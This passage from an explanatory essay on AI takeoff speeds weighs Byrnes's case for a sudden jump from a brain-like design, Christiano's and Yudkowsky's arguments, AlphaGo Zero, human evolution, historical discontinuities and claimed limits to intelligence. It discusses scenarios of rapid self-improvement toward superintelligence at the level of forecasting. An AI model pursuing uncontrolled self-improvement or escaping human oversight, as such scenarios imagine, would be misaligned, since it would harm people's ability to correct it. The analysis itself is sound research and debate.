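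The cortex is good evidence that a much better learning method is possible. It is weaker evidence that the method is simple, because nobody knows how the cortex works. Byrnes says that there are dozens of conflicting theories and that the simulations based on them are unimpressive. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who replied to the essay, thinks the brain looks far more complex than a language model. Even a simple method can be very hard to find. Byrnes guesses that the new design is 5 to 25 years away, but says nobody really knows.

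### Training on a gaming computer

Byrnes guesses that developers could train a human-level AI from scratch on something like one gaming graphics chip. He thinks this would take less than a thousandth of the computing power that language models were using in 2022. OpenAI trained GPT-4 mostly in that year, using about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, so his estimate works out to about 2 × 10²² operations or fewer.

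He expects that researchers would in practice use perhaps ten data-centre chips and that training to adult level would take a couple of weeks. Each chip can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so ten at full speed would need about 23 days for 2 × 10²² operations. His figures are therefore roughly consistent.

Another reader of the essay estimates that a human brain does about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and that running that many would have cost about $200,000 in 2025. At the same price per operation, Byrnes's figure would cost about $13,000. Both sums are tiny by AI industry standards, and tens of thousands of groups could afford either.

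These figures cover only the arithmetic, and they apply only if someone knows which arithmetic to do. Byrnes bases his guess on his views about what the brain computes, and he doesn't defend it in the essay. Moving data may also be a tighter limit than arithmetic, because the brain has a vast number of long-distance connections and graphics chips are much better at calculating than at moving data around. If the new design depends on that kind of long-distance communication, one or two chips would not be enough.

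### Thirty person-years or a million

Most of the disagreement about self-improvement is about how much work it takes to get from an interesting new design to superintelligence. Byrnes guesses 0 to 30 person-years, counted from when the design first does something impressive. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which automated research leads to superintelligence. He estimates that researchers in that scenario, most of them AIs, do millions of person-years of work to make the same progress.

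A team of 15 people can do 30 person-years of work in two years. A company with 2,000 researchers would need 500 years to do a million person-years, so it could finish quickly only if AI did most of the research. A fast takeoff therefore requires the self-improvement loop in *AI 2027* but not in Byrnes's account.

Byrnes explains the difference with a rough formula from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*:

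rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. In *AI 2027*, recalcitrance is high and rising, but automated research makes optimisation power rise even faster. Byrnes thinks recalcitrance will be low once researchers have the right design, so improvement will be fast even if optimisation power stays the same.

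He estimates that the new design would go from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence in two years or less. It could happen within a week if a single training run passes both points. The new system wouldn't know everything at first. It might be unable to answer a question about cryptocurrency, for example, but after a day of reading and experimenting it would understand the subject better than any human expert.

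The system could then improve itself, and Byrnes accepts that this might shorten the takeoff a little further. But he thinks an AI that is excellent at AI research will be so because of its general ability, which would make it excellent at most other things too, so the most important change will already have happened by then. He disagrees with Yudkowsky, who has historically put much more weight on AI's skill at AI research.

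Byrnes expects so little work mainly because he thinks the core of intelligence is simple. He also argues that language models learn mostly by imitating human text, which makes them useful early but leaves it unclear how they can go far beyond what people know. A brain-like AI would have to work things out for itself from the beginning, much as AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself. Byrnes expects that anything that could stop such an AI short of superintelligence would also have stopped it from becoming useful.

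He also sees many easy ways to improve on a human brain once the basic method works. Developers could add more neurons, run the system faster, make it more curious, copy it, and let the copies share what they learn.

Finally, he says he can't think of a bottleneck that would let the new design do impressive things but keep it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of research, and he challenges people who expect a slower takeoff to name one.

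Greenblatt suggests efficiency as a candidate. Early versions of the new design might need a thousand times as much computing power as a human brain uses in a lifetime, and he thinks removing that handicap would take a long time. The easy improvements on Byrnes's list don't rule this out, because developers could use speed, size and copying early on to compensate for a method that still works badly. They would then have used up those advantages by the time the new design passed through the human range.

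### Why nobody has found it yet

If a much better design exists and would be worth a fortune, why has nobody built it? Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with so much money at stake, but he offers some exceptions, including Bitcoin, wheels on suitcases, and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, which is thickest where players most often hit the ball. He also mentions causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations, which confused researchers for decades until Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework.

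Suitcases and baseball bats show that people can overlook a simple idea for a long time, but few people were looking for those ideas. By contrast, investors have put enormous sums into AI. Most of that money has gone to language models, so there is more room for an oversight than the total suggests. However, Byrnes says that people have also spent decades and billions of dollars trying to understand the cortex.

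His other example is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. A million-dollar prize had not produced a proof, and Byrnes doubted that billions necessarily would have. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain proof-checking software, certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The example still supports Byrnes's point that a solvable problem can stay unsolved for a very long time. It fits less well with his view that language models will be no more than handy tools in the search for a new design. In Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

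Scale could also explain why a better method is discovered late. If a method's advantage appears only on large clusters, researchers who test it on a small computer will see little benefit and may drop it. A company with a huge cluster might later try the unfashionable method at full scale and find that it works far better than expected. This jump would differ from the one in Byrnes's theory, where the design works on a gaming chip and should therefore show its strength in small experiments.

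### Christiano's argument that weaker versions come first

Christiano's objection applies to any new design. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a 2022 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, summarizes it. If people can build something impressive this year, they could probably have built a slightly worse version last year that was also impressive. A technology that transforms the world should therefore have earlier, weaker forms that noticeably change it.

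Competition strengthens the argument, because if a trivial change would make a product ten times better, some company has probably already made it. The essay compares an overhang to a company that designs better and better products for years without hiring any sales staff, then sees its sales rise sharply when it finally hires some. Firms that care about profit rarely make such a mistake, so Christiano expects few large overhangs in AI.

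He applies the same reasoning to self-improvement, and expects AI that is mediocre at it to come before AI that is great at it. In the essay, he still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

Yudkowsky replies that progress can be smooth on a graph and still feel sudden. He gives the example of an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. The rise from 5 to 15 produces a paper in a minor journal, while the rise from 66 to 200 changes society completely. Yudkowsky also argues that some inventions do nothing useful until they work. The Wright brothers did not add a bit of wingspan to an aeroplane that almost flew, and the world had no warning from a slightly worse atomic bomb before the first one. Regulation could also hide earlier progress by keeping moderately capable AI out of the economy for years after it is ready.

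A takeoff can be fast even if weaker versions of the system come first. On the earlier scale, the old best system is at 1 and the ceiling is at 1,000. If a new design starts at 0.001 and improves tenfold every three months, it takes nine months to reach 1. During that time it is worse than existing AI at everything, and few people outside the laboratory pay attention. Nine months later it reaches 1,000. The best AI has then risen a thousandfold in less than a year, even though the new design improved at a steady rate and passed through every weaker version.

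For Christiano's argument to hold, the new design must therefore spend a long time between the old best and the ceiling. Greenblatt gives several reasons why it might. Developers could combine an early version with language models, which would make it useful sooner and its effect more gradual. They would also use big clusters first. He expects somebody to use a much larger cluster to train a system that can automate big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. He adds that a simple core doesn't guarantee quick progress. A 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, but they still took many years of research.

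Byrnes agrees that his design will work badly before it works well. But he expects the early versions to attract little interest because they will be worse than language models. He doubts that combining his design with language models would help, because he thinks the cortex is the important part and AI researchers already know about most of the brain's other useful tricks.

Another reader asks him to suppose the brain depends on 20 separate innovations. Each would make an AI somewhat smarter, but each might be hard to find, so the first few could produce a modest general AI and the rest could take many more years. Evolution improves things in small steps, which suggests that each part was useful when it appeared. A third reader answers that copying a finished machine is different. Engineers developed the steam engine gradually, but a modern one copied piece by piece may not run until the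 last piece is in place.

Greenblatt's point about large clusters is the strongest objection to the idea of a superintelligence built in a basement. The brain performs an estimated 3 × 10²³ operations in a human lifetime, so a design a thousand times less efficient would need 3 × 10²⁶. That is 15 times the compute used to train GPT-4, which a leading AI company can afford. The hardware overhang that makes a jump abrupt therefore also lets developers build a crude version early. The jump would be smaller and would probably happen inside a large company, but it could still be fast, since going from a crude version to an efficient one might take only a year or two.

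### How quickly a new method reaches its limits

The size of the first jump depends partly on how quickly researchers approach a method's limit. Byrnes thinks they get close to it quickly, and that further large gains require a different method. This view supports the idea that a new design would start out near-optimal. The opposing view is that each method can be made many times more efficient through a long series of improvements that take thousands of person-years to find.

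Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that the transformer, the network design that language models adopted around 2018, was a very large step. He estimates that all later improvements to the basic learning algorithm have together made training perhaps ten times as efficient, a gain of about 30% a year.

One of his checks is nanochat, a small recent model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train and nanochat costs $73, which is roughly 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that this could break down as follows:

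| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Fitting the software to the hardware | 2.5 |
| Better training data | 8 |

The four factors, which are his guesses, multiply to 600. If they are about right, the learning algorithm of seven years ago could be improved only fivefold, at least at that size.

This history supports the case for a jump less than it seems to. Language models have become far more capable since GPT-2, and on Byrnes's account little of that progress came from changes to the basic algorithm. It came from bigger clusters, better data and new kinds of training, all of which took years. A new design could skip those years only if it needed little computing power and little human data. Byrnes believes brain-like AI would need little of either and says this strengthens his case, but he has less evidence for it than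 for the rest of his argument. He doesn't regard the history of language models as strong evidence either way.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the importance of scale in past improvements as weak evidence that the past is a poor guide to future algorithms. It says the importance of scale could support an argument for or against a software explosion, depending on the rest of the model.

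### If language models get there first

A new design makes a smaller jump if existing AI has already improved. If language models rise from 1 to 100 before somebody finds the design that starts at 500, the jump is fivefold instead of 500-fold. If they reach 500 first, there is no jump.

In 2025 Byrnes wrote that language models would never scale to superintelligence, whatever developers added to them, but he allowed that he could be wrong and encouraged others to plan for that case. He discussed the question again in February 2026 with Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*. By then he had stopped saying that language models would "plateau", because even chess programs keep getting better at chess. He said he had never had a strong opinion about how far language models would get, but that their abilities would probably have surprised him if he had been forced to guess.

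The remaining claim is narrower and concerns building new ideas on top of other new ideas. A language model keeps most of its knowledge in its weights. Anything it works out after training stays in its context window, the limited amount of text it can consult while working. Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a box for thousands of years with a virtual world to explore but no new training data. Humans in a similar position invented language, science and a global economy, but he doesn't think the models would.

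He allows that a language model might come up with an important new mathematical concept. But he thinks it can't spend months building a field on that concept while everything new stays in the context window. A single proof, even of the Riemann hypothesis, therefore doesn't refute him.

To get around the problem, Shapira suggested having a second process watch the AI, take notes and retrain it every few days. Byrnes answered that people should not infer too much from AI's success at skills such as coding, because AI companies have put exceptional effort and billions of dollars' worth of special training data into them. This is a reason for caution about other fields, but AI research consists largely of coding and experiments.

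### If AI finds the new design

Language models might also find the new design themselves. AI would then have built better AI, so the takeoff would involve a self-improvement loop after all. But Byrnes expected language models to help researchers in the way that programming libraries and search engines do, without becoming researchers themselves. Results from 2026 make that comparison hard to defend. Anthropic's agents, for instance, did far better than two human researchers on the problem of weak supervisors, although people had set the problem.

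His other reply is stronger. He is mainly concerned with what happens after the new design is found, even if language models find it. The gap between that design and earlier ones is equally large whether a person or a machine discovers it. Automated research could bring the discovery forward by years, and the loop would then explain when the takeoff happened, but the design's properties would still explain most of the takeoff's size.

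A single discovery by AI counts as self-improvement in Ord's broad sense, but it is not an intelligence explosion, which needs many rounds of self-improvement. The distinction is less clear if AI also does the work that follows. Thousands of agents might finish 30 person-years of research in days if they could divide it up and didn't have to wait for experiments. An observer would then struggle to tell how much of the takeoff came from the design and how much from the self-improvement loop.

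Byrnes has kept his overall view. In *My AGI safety research*, a review of his work dated 4 December 2026, Byrnes (2026) writes that he has worked on the same main danger since 2019. He still describes the cortex's learning algorithm as "different from and more powerful than LLMs" (large language models).

This view is hard to test by watching for the new design, because Byrnes expects the design to look unimpressive until two years or less before superintelligence. A lack of visible progress on brain-like AI would be consistent with his view, but also with no such design being within reach. A better test is whether a language model can work in an unfamiliar field for a year, store what it learns in its weights and keep building on it. If one could, it would already have the ability that Byrnes expects only from the next design, and a new design would have much less to add.

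## What Go programs and human evolution show about sudden jumps

Nobody has yet built the kind of design Byrnes expects, so the case for a one-off jump relies on precedents. The two best known are AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go in 2017, and the evolution of humans from apes. In both cases, ability rose very quickly by some standard without any program or brain redesigning itself.

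### How AlphaGo Zero learned

AlphaGo Zero combines a neural network with a search procedure. For any position on the board, the network gives a probability for each possible move and estimates who will win. The search uses these estimates to explore likely continuations, and it usually finds a stronger move than the network would choose alone. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, who built the program at DeepMind, describe its training cycle in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017):

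1. The program plays 25,000 games against itself. Before each move it runs 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds.
2. The training software adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the results of the search, and its estimates come closer to the actual winners.
3. The new network plays 400 test games against the best network so far. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over the games in step 1.

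A better network guides the search to better moves, and those moves become better examples for the next network.

The first version started with random play and trained for three days. After three hours it greedily captured stones, much like a human beginner. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the program that had trained for several months before beating the champion Lee Sedol. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days and 29 million games.

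| Program | Best-known result | Used human games | Chips for playing | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Beat the European champion, October 2015 | Yes | 176 graphics chips | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1, March 2016 | Yes | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Beat top professionals 60–0, January 2017 | Yes | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11, 2017 | No | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

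TPUs are Google's own chips for neural networks. Training took far more hardware than playing. DeepMind used 64 graphics chips just to update the network, and other machines to play the millions of training games.

AlphaGo Master had the same network design and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and used some hand-written Go features. Master was rated 1,119 points above AlphaGo Lee, and Zero was rated only 327 points above Master. This suggests that the new design mattered more than discarding human knowledge. In a separate test, Silver and colleagues found that two changes to the network's structure each raised the rating by roughly 600 points.

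### Whether AlphaGo Zero improved itself

AlphaGo Zero trained on its own games, a feedback loop in which each improvement helped with the next. This made it much better at Go but no better at designing Go programs. People had chosen its network design, search procedure and learning rule, and the program could not change them.

Its training rounds did not get shorter either. At 25,000 games a round, its 4.9 million games made up 196 rounds, which averaged 22 minutes each. A stronger player still ran 1,600 simulations before each move. In Solomonoff's model, by contrast, each improvement makes the next one arrive sooner.

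The tuning of the search settings comes closer to self-improvement. DeepMind chose these settings with an automatic method, then tuned them again for the 40-day run using the network from the 3-day run, so one system helped to set up its successor. Ord's broad definition might cover this, but people arranged the tuning, and it adjusted settings within a fixed design.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

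In 2008 Yudkowsky debated AI takeoff with the economist Robin Hanson, who expected gradual change spread across many companies. Yudkowsky argued mainly from self-improvement. In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), he notes that Go programs went from never coming close to beating a professional to far surpassing every human within two years, because people improved and simplified the design. He concludes that "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM". He also admits that he lost money betting against such rapid progress.

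Yudkowsky thought the result also counted against two other claims of Hanson's. AlphaGo Zero became stronger without centuries of human Go knowledge, although Hanson had argued that accumulated knowledge of each field matters more than a system's overall design. DeepMind pulled well ahead with a simpler program than its earlier ones, whereas Hanson expected AI to depend on components from many companies, which would stop any one laboratory from getting far ahead.

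But that lead was partly a matter of timing. Five days after Yudkowsky's post, the Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto released Leela Zero, a free Go program based on the method DeepMind had just published. Matching AlphaGo Zero still took a great deal of computing power for training, but the idea was easy to copy.

Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple, general tool. Computer science already had many tools that outperform people at particular tasks, such as methods for sorting lists. Most software has to combine such tools in complicated ways, and managing that complexity is the main difficulty. He also argued that a company can leap ahead with one product, while a country's economy grows more steadily because it combines so many activities. An AI that could do most human jobs would need a wide range of abilities, which would make it more like a country than a company.

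He was right that success at one game is weak evidence about a system with such a wide range. But AlphaGo Zero replaced several complicated parts of earlier Go programs with one network, so it did more than add a tool to the existing collection. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, which succeeded at chess and shogi (Japanese chess) with a similar method. The best chess programs of the time were so specialised that adapting them to another problem took significant human effort. AlphaZero needed only the rules of each game, although each training run produced a player of a single game.

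### Cheap practice and few competitors

Go suits this method unusually well. The program had the exact rules, so it could compute the exact result of any sequence of moves, and every finished game had a clear winner. Practice required only computing time.

AlphaGo Zero learned Go in three days by playing 4.9 million games. A person who played ten games a day for fifty years would play about 180,000, so the program played about 27 times as many. It learned quickly because it played extremely fast, but it needed far more games than a person does. If each attempt took a day, as many laboratory experiments do, 4.9 million attempts would take about 13,400 years, or about 13 years with a thousand copies working in parallel. David Silver, who led the project, acknowledged in an interview with Nature (2017) that real-world tasks would require learning from less data. Unknown rules turned out to be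 a smaller obstacle, since DeepMind's later program MuZero learned games without being told the rules.

Yudkowsky accepts that Go is a closed system, but points out that it was equally closed for humans, who took centuries to learn what they knew about it. Slow progress in other fields might therefore also reflect how slowly people learn. This is a good argument for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check many answers almost instantly. It is much weaker for biology or business, where a faster thinker still has to wait for cells to grow or customers to decide.

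Critics also question how sudden the jump was. Brundage (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, quotes the president of the British Go Association, who called AlphaGo's victory over the European champion a "large, sudden jump in strength". But AlphaGo had far more hardware than its predecessors. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, one event in November 2014 used laptops with two processor cores. Eleven months later, AlphaGo used 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips. Brundage argues that observers should have expected faster progress once someone put so much new effort, data and hardware into the problem. Hardware explains less of the later gains, because AlphaGo Zero played far better than AlphaGo Lee on a twelfth as many TPUs.

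Christiano attributes AlphaGo's jump to a lack of competition, since few people were working on Go and nobody had made the intermediate improvements. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he expects far fewer such jumps once AI attracts trillions of dollars. In a discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, he suggests that Yudkowsky overestimates the size of AlphaGo's jump and asks him to compare it with the history of chess programs.

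AlphaGo Zero shows that a program can go from beginner to superhuman in days without recursive self-improvement. It is much weaker evidence that a general AI would do the same, because a general AI would have to learn many things that it could not practise millions of times. The lack of competition matters less if the next jump comes from a neglected design, because spending on language models doesn't produce the intermediate steps of an approach that few people are trying.

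### From apes to humans

Human evolution is a precedent for a jump in general ability. As *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains the argument, the changes from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and from chimpanzees to humans each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, but the second had far greater effects. Chimpanzees are not vastly more powerful than monkeys, while humans developed mathematics, nuclear weapons and spaceships.

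Natural selection shaped the human brain, and it worked the same way however intelligent the animals became. No brain redesigned itself, so human evolution resembles a one-off jump more than an intelligence explosion. It also supports Byrnes's view that one design, in his case the cortex, can handle problems it never encountered while it was evolving.

The change was sudden only in comparison with the rest of evolution. Humans and chimpanzees diverged about seven million years ago, which is 1.4% of the 500 million years since the Cambrian period, when many major animal groups appeared. The same fraction of AI's history since the mid-1950s is about one year. The essay that makes this comparison calls it "very unlikely and forced", because nothing ties the pace of AI research to that of evolution. There were also intermediate stages, such as *Homo erectus*, which probably had language and spread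 across most of the Old World but was less dominant than modern humans.

### Culture as a slow loop

According to MIRI, Hanson instead attributed the gap between humans and chimpanzees to a one-time gain, when our ancestors became able to accumulate knowledge across generations through culture. On this view, most of the increase in power came later, from the accumulated knowledge.

A simple model shows how a small change in the brain could have such a large effect. Suppose each generation discovers ten useful things and passes on a fixed share of everything it knows. If it passes on 90%, the total eventually levels off at 100 items, because people forget ten for every ten they discover. If it passes on 99%, the total levels off at 1,000. A modest improvement in memory or teaching thus multiplies knowledge tenfold, but half of the increase takes about 69 generations, or some 1,700 years. If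 old discoveries also make new ones easier, knowledge can keep growing, and its growth can even speed up.

This would make humanity's rise a slow loop, in which knowledge helps people gain more knowledge while their brains stay much the same. Chollet's view that intelligence is mostly external to the brain fits this well. Yudkowsky partly agrees, since he says that brains selected for chipping flint and outwitting other people could later design nuclear plants by using new ways of thinking, without any biological change.

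Culture can't be the whole explanation, however. Chimpanzees raised in human homes are surrounded by human culture but don't learn algebra. Humans needed both a suitable brain and thousands of years of accumulated knowledge. If either had been missing, they would have almost none of their present power, so it makes little sense to ask what percentage of the gain came from each.

The cultural explanation has mixed implications for AI. Language models already learn from much of humanity's written knowledge, so they can't repeat the one-time gain from starting to use it. But human culture accumulated slowly partly because every child has to learn it from the beginning. In his MIRI reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky writes that civilisation "taught itself by a certain sort of self-play", since humans did not learn from aliens. AlphaGo Zero took only days to rediscover much of what people knew about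 Go. If AI systems could accumulate scientific knowledge at anything like that speed, takeoff could be fast. But it would depend on a feedback loop, so human evolution would no longer be a clear precedent for a takeoff without one.

### What evolution was selecting for

Christiano accepts that human evolution is awkward for his view that AI will progress gradually. He replies that evolution was not selecting for the ability to develop technology. Chimpanzees survive by finding food, avoiding danger and competing with one another, and skill at science would have helped them very little. Simple changes that would have made them much better at science could therefore go unused for millions of years. He expects steady progress in whatever a process selects for, but thinks anything else may change suddenly. AI companies select for usefulness, so he expects it to rise steadily.

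*Continuing the takeoffs debate* calls this the "changing selection pressures argument" and says too few people have examined it. The argument depends on whether such simple changes exist. *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?* suggests counting a change as simple if about 100,000 years of moderate selection for early forms of culture could produce it. It also imagines an experiment, which nobody can run, in which people breed monkeys by always choosing those that have made the most progress towards a technological civilisation. Christiano would expect the monkeys' progress to be much smoother than ours was, while the post leans slightly towards expecting a similar jump.

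Yudkowsky replies that humans became powerful because their intelligence was general. Building a nuclear plant requires so many different skills that natural selection could never have trained an animal in each one separately. But he concedes that AI developers are already trying to make their systems general, so generality may rise along a different curve than it did in evolution. This greatly weakens human evolution as a precedent for sudden jumps, because evolution produced general intelligence while selecting for something else, whereas developers are aiming for it and can measure partial success.

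Christiano's argument also has a gap, because developers select for test scores and for products that people will buy now, not directly for general intelligence. A design that was poor at both in its early stages could go undeveloped for years, as a talent for science did among apes. Byrnes expects his new design to have this problem at first. Human evolution shows that such a neglected ability can exist, but not that AI research has overlooked one.

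### How often technologies jump

There are only two precedents, both open to dispute, so it helps to know how common jumps are in general. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) examined 38 historical trends, such as the speed of Atlantic crossings and the height of the tallest buildings. The researchers called a jump large if it equalled more than a hundred years of progress at the old rate, and robust if it clearly departed from the earlier trend.

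They found large, robust jumps in 12 of the 38 trends, or 32%. This is closer to an upper limit than an average, because they looked for technologies that seemed likely to have jumped. Even in this selected group, a typical trend had such a jump only about once in a thousand years, or a roughly 2% chance in any twenty-year period.

Large jumps appeared in 11 of the 16 trends that concerned a single feature of a product, such as a ship's size, but in none of the six that tracked how well a product did its main job. If each of those six had the same 39% chance of a large jump as the whole group, the chance of seeing none would be about 5%. This hints that overall performance improves more smoothly, but six trends are too few to establish it. The choice of measure can also matter a lot for a single technology. Nuclear weapons released thousands of times as much energy per kilogram as earlier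 explosives, a jump worth about 7,000 years of progress, but they were not clearly a cheaper way to produce an explosion.

The survey covered two AI trends, chess and image recognition, but not Go. Neither jumped ahead of its trend by even ten years. The best chess programs improved smoothly from 1984 to 2018, as Christiano's argument implies for a game that attracted steady effort. AlexNet, an image-recognition network that helped start the deep-learning boom in 2012, was only a few years ahead of its trend.

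These figures make a hundred-year jump in AI unlikely, but a fast takeoff doesn't need one. At the recent pace of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a ten-year jump would be 140 points, almost five times the rise from o1-mini to GPT-6 Astra. The survey found robust jumps of at least ten years in 16 of the 38 trends. That share is also an upper limit, but it is high enough that a forecaster shouldn't dismiss a one-off jump merely because technology usually progresses gradually.

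*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) explains how steady progress can produce a jump. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly as fast as the best ocean liners a few years later. Aeroplanes became faster every year, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly the necessary 1,600 miles or so without stopping. The first to do so, in 1919, crossed about four times as fast as the fastest liner. People could have seen this jump coming by tracking the speed and range of aeroplanes, but not by following the crossing record alone.

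## How much room is left above human intelligence

A self-improvement loop and a one-off jump both need room above human intelligence, and Chollet thinks there is little. His 2017 essay placed the main bottlenecks outside the brain. In March 2026, in the post that Towell disputes, he argued that intelligence itself has a limit, calling it "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder, whereas many people picture it as a quantity like height, which could always be greater. Once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere, more polishing changes very little. He allows that even smart people are not quite at the limit.

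### What the ratio measures

Chollet defined the ratio in 2019, in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded to run tests of AI, sums up the definition as "skill-acquisition efficiency". A program that becomes excellent at chess after millions of games has great skill, but it may have little intelligence, because it needed so much practice. In simplified form:

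intelligence = average of [skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

The average covers a chosen range of tasks and weights each by how much people value it. Priors are the relevant knowledge a learner starts with, and experience is the relevant information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution the learner has to work out for itself.

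Suppose the shortest program that plays a new game well is 1,000 bits long. A learner starts with 200 of those bits, gets another 600 from practice, and works out the last 200. If full skill counts as 1, the ratio is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6), or 0.25. A slower learner that ends up playing equally well, but has to see all the practice material twice, has double the experience, 1.2, and a lower ratio, 0.14.

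The ratio has a limit because no learner can reliably get more information from its data than the data contain. After 100 tosses of a roughly fair coin, the share of heads typically misses the true chance by about 5 percentage points. Reducing that error to half a percentage point takes 10,000 tosses. A superintelligence that saw only the tosses would do no better, and a simple method such as Laplace's rule is already close to the best possible.

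The definition doesn't show that people are close to the limit on harder problems. In 2019 Chollet saw no reason to assume that human efficiency was an upper bound, and wrote that people might build systems that generalise better. The 2026 post therefore adds an empirical claim to the definition. The main support for that claim is that people can solve unfamiliar puzzles after seeing a few examples, which Towell accepts as evidence of very efficient learning.

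### What speed and copying would add

If people learn at 80% of the best possible efficiency, a perfect learner would be only 1.25 times as efficient. Neither a self-improvement loop nor a new design could raise intelligence in Chollet's sense above that limit. The first human-level AI would already be near-optimal in this one respect.

An AI that learned from experience as efficiently as possible could still be far more powerful than a person. Suppose a researcher needs 100 experiments to discover a rule and a perfect learner needs 80. If each experiment takes a day, the perfect learner saves 20 days, and thinking faster hardly helps. But if the experiments are calculations that take negligible time, a system that thinks a thousand times faster finishes almost a thousand times sooner. Chollet's limit would therefore restrain AI mainly in fields where experience is slow to gather.

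Chollet agrees that machines will have faster processing, unlimited working memory and perfect recall, but he plays these advantages down because people can mostly get them from external tools. That is reasonable for recall, since a database stores more than any expert can remember, but it doesn't apply to copying, because no tool lets people duplicate a trained expert. A fast takeoff is possible even if no copy learns more efficiently than a person.

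### Randomness, chaos and scarce data

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that many important tasks have a high "irreducible error", which no learner can remove because the outcome is partly random, and that people are already close to that minimum. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

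A common way of scoring forecasts shows how such a limit works. The forecaster states a probability q, and the penalty is the squared difference between q and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true chance is p, the average penalty is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Better judgement can reduce the second term to zero, but it can't change the first. For events with a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 60% has an average penalty of 0.22. A perfect forecaster, who says 70%, still has a penalty of 0.21, so almost all of the first forecaster's error is irreducible.

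However, the minimum depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose a careful reading of local news separates these events into two equal groups, with chances of 90% and 50%. The lowest possible average penalty then falls from 0.21 to 0.17. An AI that reads far more than any team of people might reduce an error that had looked irreducible. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that the evidence will probably go against both predictions, but says Narayanan and Kapoor may be closer to right than wrong about how recognisable the labour market will be in 2035.

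Chaos is a stricter limit than ordinary randomness, because small errors in measuring a chaotic system grow exponentially. Suppose the error doubles every day and a forecast becomes useless once the error has grown about a thousandfold. The forecast then lasts ten days. Instruments ten times as precise would add only 3.3 days, and instruments a million times as precise would add 20. More intelligence can't extend the forecast once the forecaster is making full use of the measurements.

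These limits apply mainly to prediction, and a capable system can often avoid the need to predict. Someone who corrects a chaotic system every hour needs to predict only an hour ahead. An engineer can choose materials that behave predictably, and a scientist who lacks data can build an instrument to collect more. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI far exceeds people in chess, where the rules leave nothing to chance, but they expect relatively few valuable tasks to resemble chess.

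They add that AI is not in any useful sense more intelligent than "people acting with the help of AI". This comparison is informative as long as the people contribute something. But they note that in chess, a person working with a program can hardly do better than accept its moves.

### Universal learners and efficient brains

Another argument is that human intelligence is already universal. A person with enough paper and time can carry out any procedure a computer can, and can learn a difficult concept by breaking it into parts. On this view, chimpanzees lack a kind of generality that people have, and there is no higher kind for AI to reach. AI might work faster or remember more, but people could eventually understand anything it discovered.

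Most of the difference is in how long "eventually" takes. Someone who did one operation a second would need about 600 quadrillion years to repeat GPT-4's training by hand, which is tens of millions of times the age of the universe. A takeoff lasts months or years, so what people could understand with unlimited time matters little.

Carrying out a procedure is also much easier than finding it. Many students can check each line of a proof that they would never have discovered. People differ greatly in whether and how quickly they learn abstract subjects, so the ability to learn "anything" seems to be a matter of degree. If it is, a machine could have more of that ability than the cleverest person.

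In *Brain Efficiency* (2022), Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, argued that the brain is close to the best that physics allows for a computer of its size and power. Moving a signal across a distance takes energy, for instance, and a rearranged brain would still have to move its signals. If he is right, engineers can't expect to build something that does vastly more computing than a brain on the same power.

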